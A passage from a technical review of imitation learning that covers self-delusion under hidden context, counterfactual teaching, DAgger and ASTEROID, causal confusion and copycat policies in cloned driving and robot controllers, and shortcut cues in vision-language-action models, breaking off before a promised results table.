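In the highway example, the imitator makes one decision and never finds out what the light was. In a long task where θ stays fixed, it can gather evidence about θ and improve. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) examines when such an imitator eventually earns as much per step as the expert. Some early mistakes are unavoidable because the imitator doesn't yet know θ, so the paper measures only the long-run average loss per step.

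Swamy and colleagues compare cloning, which trains on the expert's runs, with training on on-policy data, the situations that the learner's own actions produced. They bound the learner's average loss per step in each case. The on-policy bound is the prediction error that remains in the long run, multiplied by the most the expert can lose while recovering from a mistake. The cloning bound is the sum of the errors over the whole run. Suppose a learner has an error of 0.1 on each of the first five steps and none afterwards. Its average loss must go to zero under the on-policy bound, but can stay at about 0.5 per step indefinitely under the cloning bound. They also prove that on some tasks a clone's loss roughly equals its bound.

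Early errors do so much harm because the clone treats its own wrong action as the expert's and may repeat it. Swamy and colleagues call this latching.

The on-policy guarantee holds only if the history eventually reveals enough about θ, whatever the learner does, and the network can represent a policy that uses this information. The learner must also be able to recover from early mistakes without too great a loss. In a bandit, a wrong pull loses one reward, but a driver who learns about ice by sliding off the road may be unable to use what they learned.

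Swamy and colleagues tested their argument on a five-armed bandit with adjustable error rates for the expert and the feedback, using 2,000 pulls and 100 trials for each setting. A learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. A learner that conditioned on its actions matched the expert in some settings, but in others it kept pulling the arm it had first chosen at random, which was right one time in five. A slight change in either error rate could switch it from one result to the other. Swamy and colleagues computed both learners from exact formulas, so the experiment compares two ways of updating beliefs but does not show what a network would learn from either kind of training.

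Their tests with trained networks are closer to practice. In one, a simulated running robot had to reach a target speed that only the expert knew, while the learner saw only whether it was too fast or too slow. A memory of the last five steps should have helped the learner work out the target, but it made the cloned policy worse on average. With on-policy training, the same memory neither sharply reduced nor clearly increased reward, but the learner eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without memory. These results come from four runs per method.

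The learner doesn't necessarily need an expert who can answer questions. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound for methods in which the learner acts in a simulator and adjusts its policy until the expert's runs don't score higher than its own under any candidate reward function. Vuorio and colleagues also assume that θ stays fixed during a run and require further interaction with an expert or a simulator. They give no bound on the imitation gap for this setting, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* shows that a bound of the kind Shao and colleagues prove can be applied to it.

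### Letting the model act and then asking the expert

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that produces the missing examples directly. They call it counterfactual teaching, because the model's loss depends on what the expert would have done in its place. It works as follows:

1. The trainer draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model assigns a probability to each action and samples one.
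3. The expert names the action it would have taken. The model's loss is its log-loss on that action. The trainer then discards the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the model's action. The model has predicted this response too, and its loss is the usual log-loss.
5. The model's action and the response are added to the history, and the next round begins.

In the third step, an expert who knows θ chooses the next action in situations created by a model that does not know θ. No recording contains these choices. In the bandit example, 130,000 of the model's runs begin with an unrewarded pull of arm 3. The expert would name arm 3 next in 60% of the 10,000 runs where it is the best arm and in 10% of the other 120,000. That makes 18,000 runs, or 14%, which is the right probability of pulling arm 3 again for a model that chose the first pull itself.

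The general proof uses the same idea. The probability of a training run is the product of the probabilities of θ, the model's actions and the responses. The model chose its actions from the history alone, so their probabilities don't depend on θ and cancel in Bayes' rule. This leaves the posterior under intervention from the Bayesian control rule. A network that minimizes the loss and is flexible enough to represent the solution will therefore act on the correct posterior over θ, without being told which symbols in its history are interventions.

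The method resembles DAgger, an algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011). In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains on these labels together with the earlier ones. DAgger was meant to stop small errors from leading the learner into situations it had never seen, a benefit that shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the expert has information hidden from the learner, the expert's labels remain necessary however good the learner's predictions are, because the learner would get the wrong policy from the recorded demonstrations.

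DAgger corrects self-delusion only if the learner can use its history. A learner that sees only its current observation can't mistake its past actions for evidence about θ, but it can't accumulate real evidence about θ either. In Weihs and colleagues' corridor, the expert's labels for such a learner would be half "left" and half "right" at every point where the goal is out of sight, so the learner would keep wandering.

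Counterfactual teaching also requires an expert who knows θ and can respond throughout the model's runs. In a simulator, that expert can be a program with access to the full state. A human driver would have to say at each moment what they would do in a situation created by the model's steering. Shao and colleagues consider such an expert unrealistic in many applications.

### Learning to search from an expert who never searches

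The decision-pretrained transformer shows one way a learner can pick up searching from an expert's labels, even though the expert never has to search. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the transformer's training data are made. A separate policy that does not know θ interacts with a task and produces a history. The trainer then picks a random situation from the same task and asks an expert who knows θ for the right action there. The network learns to predict that action from the history and the situation.

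The actions in these histories came from neither the network nor the expert. Because they were chosen without knowledge of θ, they contain no evidence about it. Conditioning on them therefore does no harm, and a perfectly trained network would behave like a posterior sampler. But the training data have to cover the histories the network will meet when it acts. A five-armed bandit with two possible rewards has 10 possible histories after one pull and 10 billion after ten. In a robot task with camera images, random histories will rarely include the useful ones.

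Poddar and colleagues reduce this burden by training on the learner's own histories. Their method, ASTEROID, alternates between letting the learner try a task and training it to predict what an expert would do in the same task, given the record of those attempts. In their example, a goal lies behind one of three doors and stays there for several episodes. The expert knows which door it is, but the learner can find out only by trying them.

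In the initial round, the learner trains on the expert's runs alone and learns to choose each door a third of the time, regardless of what happened before. In the next round, it plays one episode and the expert then demonstrates the task with the goal in the same place. If the learner found the goal, the expert goes to the same door. If the learner failed at door A, the expert goes to B in half of such cases and to C in the other half. In the following round, the learner plays two episodes before the expert does. The labels after each history come to this:

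| What the learner has tried | Where the goal can be | The expert's next door |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B or C | A, B or C, one third each |
| A, without success | B or C | B or C, one half each |
| A and B, without success | C | C |
| A, with success | A | A |

The expert always goes straight to the goal, so no single demonstration shows a search. The learner learns to search from how the demonstrations vary with its own failed attempts. The initial learner needs three attempts on average to find the goal, and 30% of the time it fails to find it within three. A learner that has fully learned the table needs two attempts on average and never more than three.

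ASTEROID also differs from DAgger in that it trains on the expert's whole run after the learner's attempts, whereas DAgger queries the expert about one step at a time. In a corridor, the expert's run keeps going in one direction, so a learner that imitates it will follow one guess to the end instead of wandering. This brings back a limited form of self-delusion within the episode. If the episode fails, it is added to the record of attempts, where the learner has been trained to treat it as a failed guess.

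Poddar and colleagues prove that ASTEROID approximates posterior sampling under three informally stated conditions: the learner's histories and the expert's labels must come from independent sources, training must cover the histories that the learner produces, and the loss from any single episode must be bounded. If the learner's average error on its own histories is ε, its loss over K episodes exceeds that of posterior sampling by at most a constant times εK. For a learner trained on a fixed set of histories, the extra loss can grow in proportion to εK², because its errors lead it to histories outside that set. With an error of 0.01 and 50 episodes, εK is 0.5 and εK² is 25.

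The bound is useful only if ε is small. Good performance does not prove that ε is small, as the decision-pretrained transformer's results in bandits showed.

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including grid worlds, mazes, a search for household objects and robot manipulation. With the same number of attempts at test time, it earned about twice as much reward as the alternatives. In some robot tasks, it needed about a hundredth as much interaction during training as reinforcement learning. The decision-pretrained transformer almost never succeeded at controlling a simulated four-legged robot that had to find a hidden goal. DAgger did worse than ordinary cloning under partial observability. Poddar and colleagues contrast this with ASTEROID's use of the history and of supervision over several steps.

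In a real-world test, a robot arm had to pick up a cube with its cameras off, using only the positions of its joints and gripper. After a failed grasp, a cloned policy moved into situations unlike its training data and did not recover, while the ASTEROID policy tried other places on the table. Poddar and colleagues report a 40% increase in success. They ran only ten trials with randomly placed cubes, so a few different outcomes would change that figure considerably. The simulation results have more support because most environments used three training seeds.

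ASTEROID was also compared with Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model that controlled a simulated arm by writing short programs. The task was to find a peg using only a wrist camera and insert it into a hole. ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time and Claude about 50%. When Claude could observe the full state, it succeeded about 65% of the time, so poor searching accounts for only part of its failures. ASTEROID also had the advantage of being trained specifically for this task, while Claude used a system it had built from three demonstrations and access to the simulator.

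ASTEROID can only teach searches that consist of actions an informed expert would take. In the four-door task of Weihs and colleagues, the expert never tries codes on the first door, so the labels never include that action, however often the learner fails. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that posterior sampling is not the most efficient way to explore and that a learner's trial attempts may be unsafe.

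### Retraining on the model's own games

Without an expert to provide labels, a model can still learn what its own actions lead to. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* tests this with a padlock made of 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. The code for the first ten switches is the same in every game, while the code for the last five changes between games. The experts in the training games know the whole code, so they need at most 15 flips.

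A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed digits but has no information about the other five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches. When the model plays, it sets those switches by guesswork but still predicts that the lock will open, as it would after an expert's moves. The experimenters measured this delusion as the relative entropy between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the true probability. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score ln 4, or about 1.386.

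They then let the model play, marked each game as a success if the lock opened and a failure if it didn't, and trained the model further on these games.

| | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the false certainty but hardly changed how often the model opened the lock. If the other ten switches were already right, blindly flipping each of the last five once would try 6 of their 32 possible settings, including the starting one, and so would open the lock about 19% of the time. Both versions of the model did slightly worse than that. Trying all 32 settings takes at least 31 flips. The expert games were still useful because they taught the model the ten fixed digits. The success rate after random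 play is about what luck would give, because 15 flips reach at most 16 of the whole lock's 32,768 possible settings.

According to the accompanying proof, the delusion disappears because retraining replaces the probabilities the model learned from the expert's games with those from its own games. The outcomes in the expert's games reflect probabilities conditioned on the action. When the model plays, its action does not depend on θ, so the outcomes reflect the probabilities under intervention. In the prize-or-frog game, retraining would lower the predicted chance of a prize from 1 to the correct 1/2.

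For this to work, the trainer must draw a new θ for each game and let the real environment determine the result. The trainer doesn't need to know θ. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model trains on its own output without outside correction, the training only confirms its delusions. If the trainer had recorded the model's predictions in the padlock games instead of whether the lock opened, every guess would have gone into the new training data as a success.

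Real outcomes teach the model what to expect from its actions, but not what an informed expert would have done next. After a failed attempt at the padlock, the games contain only the model's own next flip, which may be a poor one. A trainer who knew the code could label that moment with the flip an expert would make, as in counterfactual teaching. Over many games, the labels would cover all the codes that the failed attempts had not ruled out, and the model could learn to keep searching.

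## How does a cloned policy mistake an effect of an action for its cause?

Self-delusion depends on hidden information, but a clone can also fail when it receives everything the expert used, because recordings usually also contain information the expert didn't use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

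### Why the light predicts braking

A pedestrian who steps into the road stays there for a few seconds, so a driver who brakes at one moment is still braking at the next. Braking also turns on the brake light. The light is therefore correlated with the driver's next action, although neither causes the other.

De Haan and colleagues write X for the current state, made up of features X₁ to Xₙ, and A for the expert's action. Some features cause the action, and the rest are nuisance variables, which correlate with it without causing it. The confounder Z consists of the previous state and action. It influences the light, because the previous action switched it on or off, and it influences the next action, because some of what was on the road before is still there.

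Such a light can predict the driver's actions well, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the driver makes ten decisions a second, starts braking in 1% of the steps that follow a step without braking, and stops braking in 5% of the steps that follow a step with braking. The driver then brakes in one step out of six. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 1.7% of steps, so it predicts 98.3% of the driver's actions. But when this policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy does not brake, the light stays off, and the policy never brakes. If it sampled its actions from the recorded frequencies instead, it would brake about as often as the driver, but at times unrelated to the traffic.

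Testing the policy on held-out recordings cannot reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies braking in those too. Recording more often makes the mistake even harder to detect. At a hundred decisions a second, the same starts and stops would make up only 0.17% of the steps, so a policy that copied the light would look almost perfect.

### What the driver would do if someone else switched the light

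An experimenter could test whether the light affects the driver's braking by turning it on and off with a separate switch. The braking would not change. De Haan and colleagues therefore say a clone should learn p(A | do(X)), the probability of each expert action A when someone sets the state X from outside. They argue that any change in the states a policy encounters can be treated as an intervention on X. A policy that predicts p(A | do(X)) correctly would then keep working when its own actions change those states.

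They also prove that getting p(A | do(X)) right requires the right causal graph. Their candidate graphs all have arrows from Z to every feature, and differ only in which features have an arrow to A. Intervening on X deletes the arrows from Z, after which a feature is connected with the action only if it has an arrow to A. The proof assumes that effects don't cancel out, so every feature with such an arrow does affect the action. If two models give the same p(A | do(X)) for every state and action, the same features must therefore affect the action in both, so their graphs are identical.

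Finding those arrows from recordings alone is harder. A standard method checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added the previous action to the two features that describe the car. The two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shared 0.65 bits, so it looked more relevant than one of the causes. Once Z was known, all three fell below 0.03 bits, so none of them would have counted as a cause under this method.

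The method fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state. Once those are known, the current state adds no information, even though the expert is responding to it. Many control tasks have at least some features determined in this way, so de Haan and colleagues turn to experiments.

### Five tasks with the previous action in view

To measure the damage, de Haan and colleagues trained clones on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were trained by reinforcement learning. Each task had two versions. In the confounded version, the clone's input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no added symbol. Both versions used the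 same networks and demonstrations.

All the clones reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. In the original version, their scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. In the confounded version, the clones either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did as well. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action had a lower validation loss than the other clone but played worse.

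The previous action is an artificial addition here, but any record of the recent past can reveal what the expert just did. De Haan and colleagues point to driving models that got worse when engineers gave them such a record.

### Searching for the right inputs

Each feature either causes the action or does not, so n features allow 2ⁿ causal graphs. The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* starts by training one network to act under all of them. For each training example, the trainer picks a graph at random, zeroes the features that the graph leaves out, and gives the network the remaining features and a list of which ones are in use. The network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of features, so the trainer can later choose a subset and get the policy for that graph.

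MountainCar has three features and therefore eight graphs, few enough to try one by one. Hopper has 14 features and 16,384 graphs. The search gives each feature one weight and raises it if policies that use the feature do better, so it doesn't have to test every graph. This assumes that the features' contributions are roughly additive.

There are two ways to find out which policies do better:

1. In a search by returns, the trainer draws a graph, lets its policy play one episode and records the return, which is the total reward. A linear regression of the returns on the features in use gives new weights, and the next draw favours features with high weights.
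2. In a search by expert queries, the trainer collects situations by letting the policies act, picks those in which they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. The regression then uses each policy's error on the expert's answers.

Game screens need an extra step because a pixel may belong to the ball at one moment and to the background at the next. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network called a β-VAE to compress each screen into 30 numbers (50 for UpNDown), each of which tends to describe a separate aspect of the picture. This compression lowered scores somewhat even when the screen didn't show the previous action.

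On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns identified the true causes and came close to the original version's scores within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched clones that had used the compressed screens without the extra symbol, and on Enduro it recovered part of the lost score. To check which features the search had kept in Pong, De Haan and colleagues replaced the rejected ones with random values and redrew the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place, while the symbol for the previous action changed.

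Expert queries also improved the clones on MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. For example, a Pong player can agree with the expert in most frames and still miss the ball in the few that decide the point.

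The search also depends on having features that separate causes from nuisance variables. To test this, de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three features together by a fixed random rotation, so that each new feature contained a bit of the previous action. These are the scores, where closer to zero is better:

| | Separate features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 episodes of search by returns | −137 | −145 |
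| After 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

The drop with expert queries is substantial, but the 8-point drop with returns is less convincing because the comparison has no error bars and MountainCar scores can vary by more than 8 points between runs.

Demonstrations teach the network how to act on each selection of features, but rewards determine which selection it uses, so the success of the search by returns does not show that cloning alone can find causes. The trainer adds only 3 bits of information about outcomes in MountainCar and at most 30 in Pong, but the demonstrations did not supply that information. The finished policy still has no access to the reward. If the reward changed, the policy would go on acting as before until someone repeated the search.

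### Randomizing where the expert starts

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for nuisance variables without querying the expert or using rewards. Their method requires the trainer to be able to choose each demonstration's starting state. Trainers can often decide where the car and the pedestrians start, even though most cannot switch a brake light on and off mid-drive.

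The method assumes that experts respond only to observations that reflect the underlying state of the task. If an observation affects the expert's action, some part of the state must therefore affect the action through that observation. So the trainer sets the starting state at random and records many demonstrations. For each observation, the trainer uses a statistical test to check whether some part of the starting state is related both to the observation and to one of the expert's next few actions. If no part is, the trainer hides the observation from the clone.

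The random start is important because the conditions at the start of an ordinary drive may influence several things at once. If drives that begin in heavy traffic also tend to begin with the brake on, the light is related to the traffic from the start, and the test would keep the light. Assigning the traffic at random removes that relationship.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method never hides a real cause, although it may fail to hide a nuisance variable. For example, it would keep a car's speedometer even if the driver never looked at it, because the speedometer reading and the driver's braking both depend on the car's starting speed. The proof requires that the expert follows the same rule throughout and reacts within a known number of steps. The trainer must also be able to measure the underlying state, which is easy in a simulator but often hard outside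 one.

### When the reason is in view and when it is hidden

In the brake-light case, the clone's camera shows the pedestrian, but in the prize-or-frog game nothing in the input shows where the prize is. Choosing better features can therefore fix causal confusion, but it cannot supply the information missing in self-delusion. Hiding past actions can even do harm in self-delusion, because the clone needs them to interpret its rewards.

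Researchers disagree about how closely self-delusion and causal confusion are related. Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to observational confounding, but they don't cite de Haan and colleagues' paper there, so the remark doesn't directly settle the matter. Shao and colleagues place both failures in their framework for hidden confounders. They treat the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden variable that influences both the braking and the light, though they acknowledge that studies of causal confusion assume the clone can observe the hazard.

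A small change to the driving example turns one failure into the other. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard, and hazards come and go at the rates given earlier. The clone receives a camera reading (hazard or no hazard) and the state of the light, which shows whether the driver was braking one step ago. The table gives the probability that the driver brakes given these two inputs, first for a camera that is always right and then for one that is wrong in one step out of twenty, as it might be in mist. These probabilities are the best predictions the clone could learn from any amount of data.

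| Camera shows | Light | Camera always right | Camera wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | On | 1 | 0.997 |
| Hazard | Off | 1 | 0.16 |
| No hazard | On | 0 | 0.50 |
| No hazard | Off | 0 | 0.0005 |

With the perfect camera, the light makes no difference to the best prediction. A clone that relies on the light has learned the wrong rule, and enough data could correct the mistake. With the imperfect camera, the light is evidence about what the driver saw, so the best predictor has to use it. If the camera shows a hazard while the light is off, a false alarm is more likely than a new hazard, so the probability of braking is only 0.16. A clone that always takes the more likely action will never start to brake.

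This second failure is self-delusion. In the recordings, when the light is off, it means that an informed driver saw no hazard a moment ago, but when the clone is driving, it means only that the clone did not brake. Covering the light would raise the error on the recordings from 1.7% to 5%, but the clone would then rely on its camera and brake in 95% of the steps with a hazard.

### The objection that this is only covariate shift

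In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue that de Haan and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem. Spencer and colleagues think it occurs because the clone drifts into situations the expert didn't encounter, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls covariate shift. For example, a clone that brakes by mistake sees the effect of its own braking and brakes again.

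Spencer and colleagues mainly argue that the state X and the action A are not confounded in de Haan and colleagues' tasks. Confounding requires P(A | do(X)) to differ from P(A | X), and they say the two are equal here because all the variables are observed. The previous state and action influence the expert's next action only through the current state, which the clone receives in full. Given unlimited data that covers every situation, ordinary cloning would then learn the expert's rule.

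The perfect-camera column is consistent with the explanation of Spencer and colleagues, who attribute this mistake to too little data or a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. In about 167 of 10,000 recorded steps, the driver has just started or stopped braking, and the light and the road point to different actions. A network that can represent the driver's rule could eliminate its remaining error only by learning to respond to the road. A network that cannot represent the rule has to make some errors, and these tend to occur in situations that the clone's own actions make more common. For example, a hazard with the light off makes up 0.8% of the driver's steps but one in six steps for a clone that never brakes, 20 times as many.

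This diagnosis suggests a different remedy, a family of methods that Spencer and colleagues call ALICE. The simplest version runs the clone in a simulator and estimates how many times more often it meets each situation than the expert did. Training then weights the recorded examples of that situation by this ratio. In the driving example, each recorded hazard with the light off would count 20 times, so copying the light would raise the loss as much in training as on the road. Spencer and colleagues prove that if these weights are accurate, the clone's loss over T steps grows at most in proportion to T instead of T². The expert must have visited every situation that the clone reaches, at least occasionally, because reweighting cannot add missing examples.

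Their experiments support the objection in part. They cloned experts from 25 demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an extra input, and trained the networks for longer than is usual. These are the average scores with their reported spread:

| | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4514 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
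| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |

On MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues found a clear effect, the previous action did no harm. This fits the view that better training can solve the problem when the state is fully visible. The average scores for Ant and Walker2d fell by 13% and 17%, but the scores vary too much to say whether the previous action was responsible. The comparison leaves out Hopper, the Atari games, and any task where the clone lacks some of the expert's information.

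The Pong result is harder to fit into Spencer and colleagues' account. Adding the previous action lowered the loss, which could not have happened if the screens contained everything the expert used and the network made full use of them. Either the drawn symbol was easier for the network to use than the ball and paddles, which would be the kind of limitation they have in mind, or the two frames the network received left out something that affected the expert's choice. De Haan and colleagues' results do not show which explanation is right.

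Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would make a clone perform badly even with unlimited data. Their reweighting would not help with the imperfect camera. It can give more weight to recorded cases where a hazard is visible and the light is off, but the driver brakes in only 16% of those cases, so a flexible network would still predict a 16% chance of braking.

An expert who labelled the clone's own drives would choose differently. If the clone never brakes, the light is always off and carries no information, and a camera reading of "hazard" is correct 79% of the time. The expert would therefore choose to brake in 79% of the steps with that reading, compared with 16% for the same input in the recordings. Engineers can use this comparison to tell the two problems apart. If the expert's choices for the same input have the same frequencies in both sets of drives and only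 the mix of inputs has changed, the problem is covariate shift, and more data or better weights may solve it. If the frequencies differ, as they do here, something that the clone cannot observe influenced the expert.

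## Do driving and robot policies trained by cloning still follow the wrong cues?

Even without seeing a brake light, a policy can infer the driver's last action from two camera images taken a moment apart, because they show whether the car is speeding up, slowing down or standing still. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call a policy that learns to repeat this action a copycat. They consider such copying the most common form of causal confusion, and expect it wherever the expert's actions change rarely and recent observations reveal the previous action.

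Suppose a driver switches between the brake and the throttle once in every 50 frames. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts 49 of every 50 actions correctly, or 98%. A policy that chose its actions by looking at the road and got 97% of them right would score lower on the recordings but drive better. If the car is stopped at a red light with the brake on, the policy that repeats the previous action keeps the brake on after the light turns green.

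Engineers could prevent this by giving the policy only the current image, but a single image does not show how fast the other cars are moving. Including the recent past provides that information but also reveals the last action.

### Clones that repeat themselves

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on six simulated robots. Their clones received the positions of the robot's joints but not its velocities or the outside forces on it. Some clones received only the current positions, and others received the previous positions too. The researchers trained a network to predict each robot's next action from its last nine actions alone. Its error was much smaller for clones with a history than for the experts, by a factor of about eight for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and nearly forty for a humanoid. One two-legged clone fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent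 it. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

A fallen robot is predictable whatever made it fall, so these errors alone do not prove that copying caused the failures. A better test is to remove the cue and see whether the robot improves.

To do this, Wen and colleagues train three networks together. The first compresses recent observations into a short code, and the second turns the code into an action. The third predicts the previous action from the code, and training penalizes the first network whenever the third succeeds. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next one, because the two are usually similar. The third network therefore also receives the correct next action. While a driver keeps braking, the next action is enough to predict the previous one, so nothing needs to be removed from the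 code. When the driver switches from the brake to the throttle, the next action no longer matches the previous one, and training discourages the first network from encoding that the driver was braking.

These are the average rewards over five training runs:

| | Clone, current positions only | Clone with history | Clone with history, last action hidden | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
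| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

The history clearly helped in four of the six tasks, so the clones were using it for more than copying. Hiding the last action helped further in all six, though only a little for the humanoid. The improvement did not come from better prediction. In Hopper, the hiding step alone more than doubled the reward while raising the error in predicting the expert's next action more than tenfold.

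The method needs no further access to the expert or a simulator, but engineers must already know which variable is misleading. DAgger, with 1,000 expert queries, did even better in several tasks and came close to the expert's performance. Wen and colleagues also report that their method had not yet significantly improved policies that work from camera images, which most cars and robots use.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

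According to Wen and colleagues, several earlier projects had found that policies worked best with a single image, even though a longer history improved their predictions on held-out recordings. *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) tested driving networks in a simulator based on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network with access to earlier frames predicted the recorded driving better but drove worse. To improve the driving, Wang, Devin and colleagues detected the cars and pedestrians in the image and redrew them as seen from above, which made their positions easier for the network to use. With this extra view, the network caused less than half as many collisions as earlier methods that relied on detected objects.

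In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) studied what they call the inertia problem, in which a car stops and never moves again. They trained networks on different amounts of recorded driving, four times each. Among networks that had not first been trained on ordinary photographs, the share of test drives that ended in inertia grew with the amount of data. In one test condition, dense traffic in a new town with new weather, doubling the data from 50 to 100 hours made the driving worse overall.

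A wait at a traffic light suggests why more hours of recorded driving may not help. If a driver waits for 30 seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the recording contains 300 frames of a stationary car, and the driver keeps waiting after 299 of them. More recordings add more waits in about the same proportions, so a network that fits them closely will predict even more confidently that a stationary car will stay still.

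Inertia can result from causal confusion or self-delusion. It is causal confusion if the camera shows the light turning green and the policy still keeps the car stopped. If the light is outside the camera's view, the cause may be self-delusion, where the policy treats its own waiting as evidence that the light is red.

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) try to find the real causes of a driver's speed. They compress a bird's-eye view of the traffic into 128 numbers and test whether the past values of each number improve predictions of future speed beyond all the other available information, including past speeds. Two numbers passed the test, and a small network uses them to set the speed. In the CARLA driving simulator, this cut inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. They measure both because a policy can easily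 reduce inertia by pressing the throttle more often, but it then hits more cars. The test identifies true causes only if the observations include everything that affects the speed, so it can still pick the wrong cues when the traffic light is out of view.

These driving experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and took place in simulators, so they do not show how often current self-driving systems have the problem. There is evidence from 2025 and 2026 for robot arms, much of it from physical machines.

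### A camera angle that stands for a task

Many of the newest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, train it on demonstrations from many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks they need.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many sources. In a simulator, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three policies consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part. Something other than the instruction determined which task they performed. This test doesn't show what it was, and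 Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the particular cues that policies learn from such large collections.

Researchers deliberately made the camera view a misleading cue for a real robot arm. They filmed the arm with two cameras, and each camera recorded only demonstrations with its own object and instruction. They then fine-tuned π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on these recordings. When the robot was given the second camera's instruction while seeing through the first camera, it tended to carry out the first camera's instruction.

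Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, ran a similar test in simulation, with one group of tasks filmed only from the left and another only from the right. When they swapped the sides, an ordinary clone never completed the task it had been told to do. It scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 for performing the task originally filmed from the side it now saw. Difficulty with the new angle could explain why the robot failed at its assigned task, but not why it performed the other one.

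Xing and colleagues explain how such cues arise when engineers combine recordings from separate sources. Suppose a dataset has two equal parts that share no viewpoints and no tasks. Within each part, every viewpoint occurs with every task equally often. They measure how closely viewpoint and task are linked across the whole dataset by

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety within the parts, the sum of the entropies of viewpoint and task in each. With one viewpoint and one task per part, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks per part, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link is 1/3.

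The link shrinks because there is more to know about the task, but the viewpoint indicates which half of the data the task belongs to. This is still one bit of information. Overlap between the parts of the data can reduce that amount. If half of all demonstrations showed a third object, filmed equally often by both cameras, the viewpoint would provide only half a bit about the task.

Xing and colleagues corrected their robot's behavior by adding demonstrations with a third object from both viewpoints, although the two original objects still appeared from one viewpoint each. In a separate attempt, they used an image generator to redraw every recording from the other camera's viewpoint.

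Kim and colleagues changed what the policy has to learn and left the task demonstrations as they were. They trained an encoder on other recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and camera settings, so that it would give similar codes to the same events. The policy then had to predict the code for the next few moments and base its actions partly on that prediction. On a real robot, they linked the viewpoint to the target's colour during training and reversed the link for the test.

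The table gives the results on physical robots after the viewpoints were swapped. Xing and colleagues score the tendency to do the wrong task from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues report it as a percentage.

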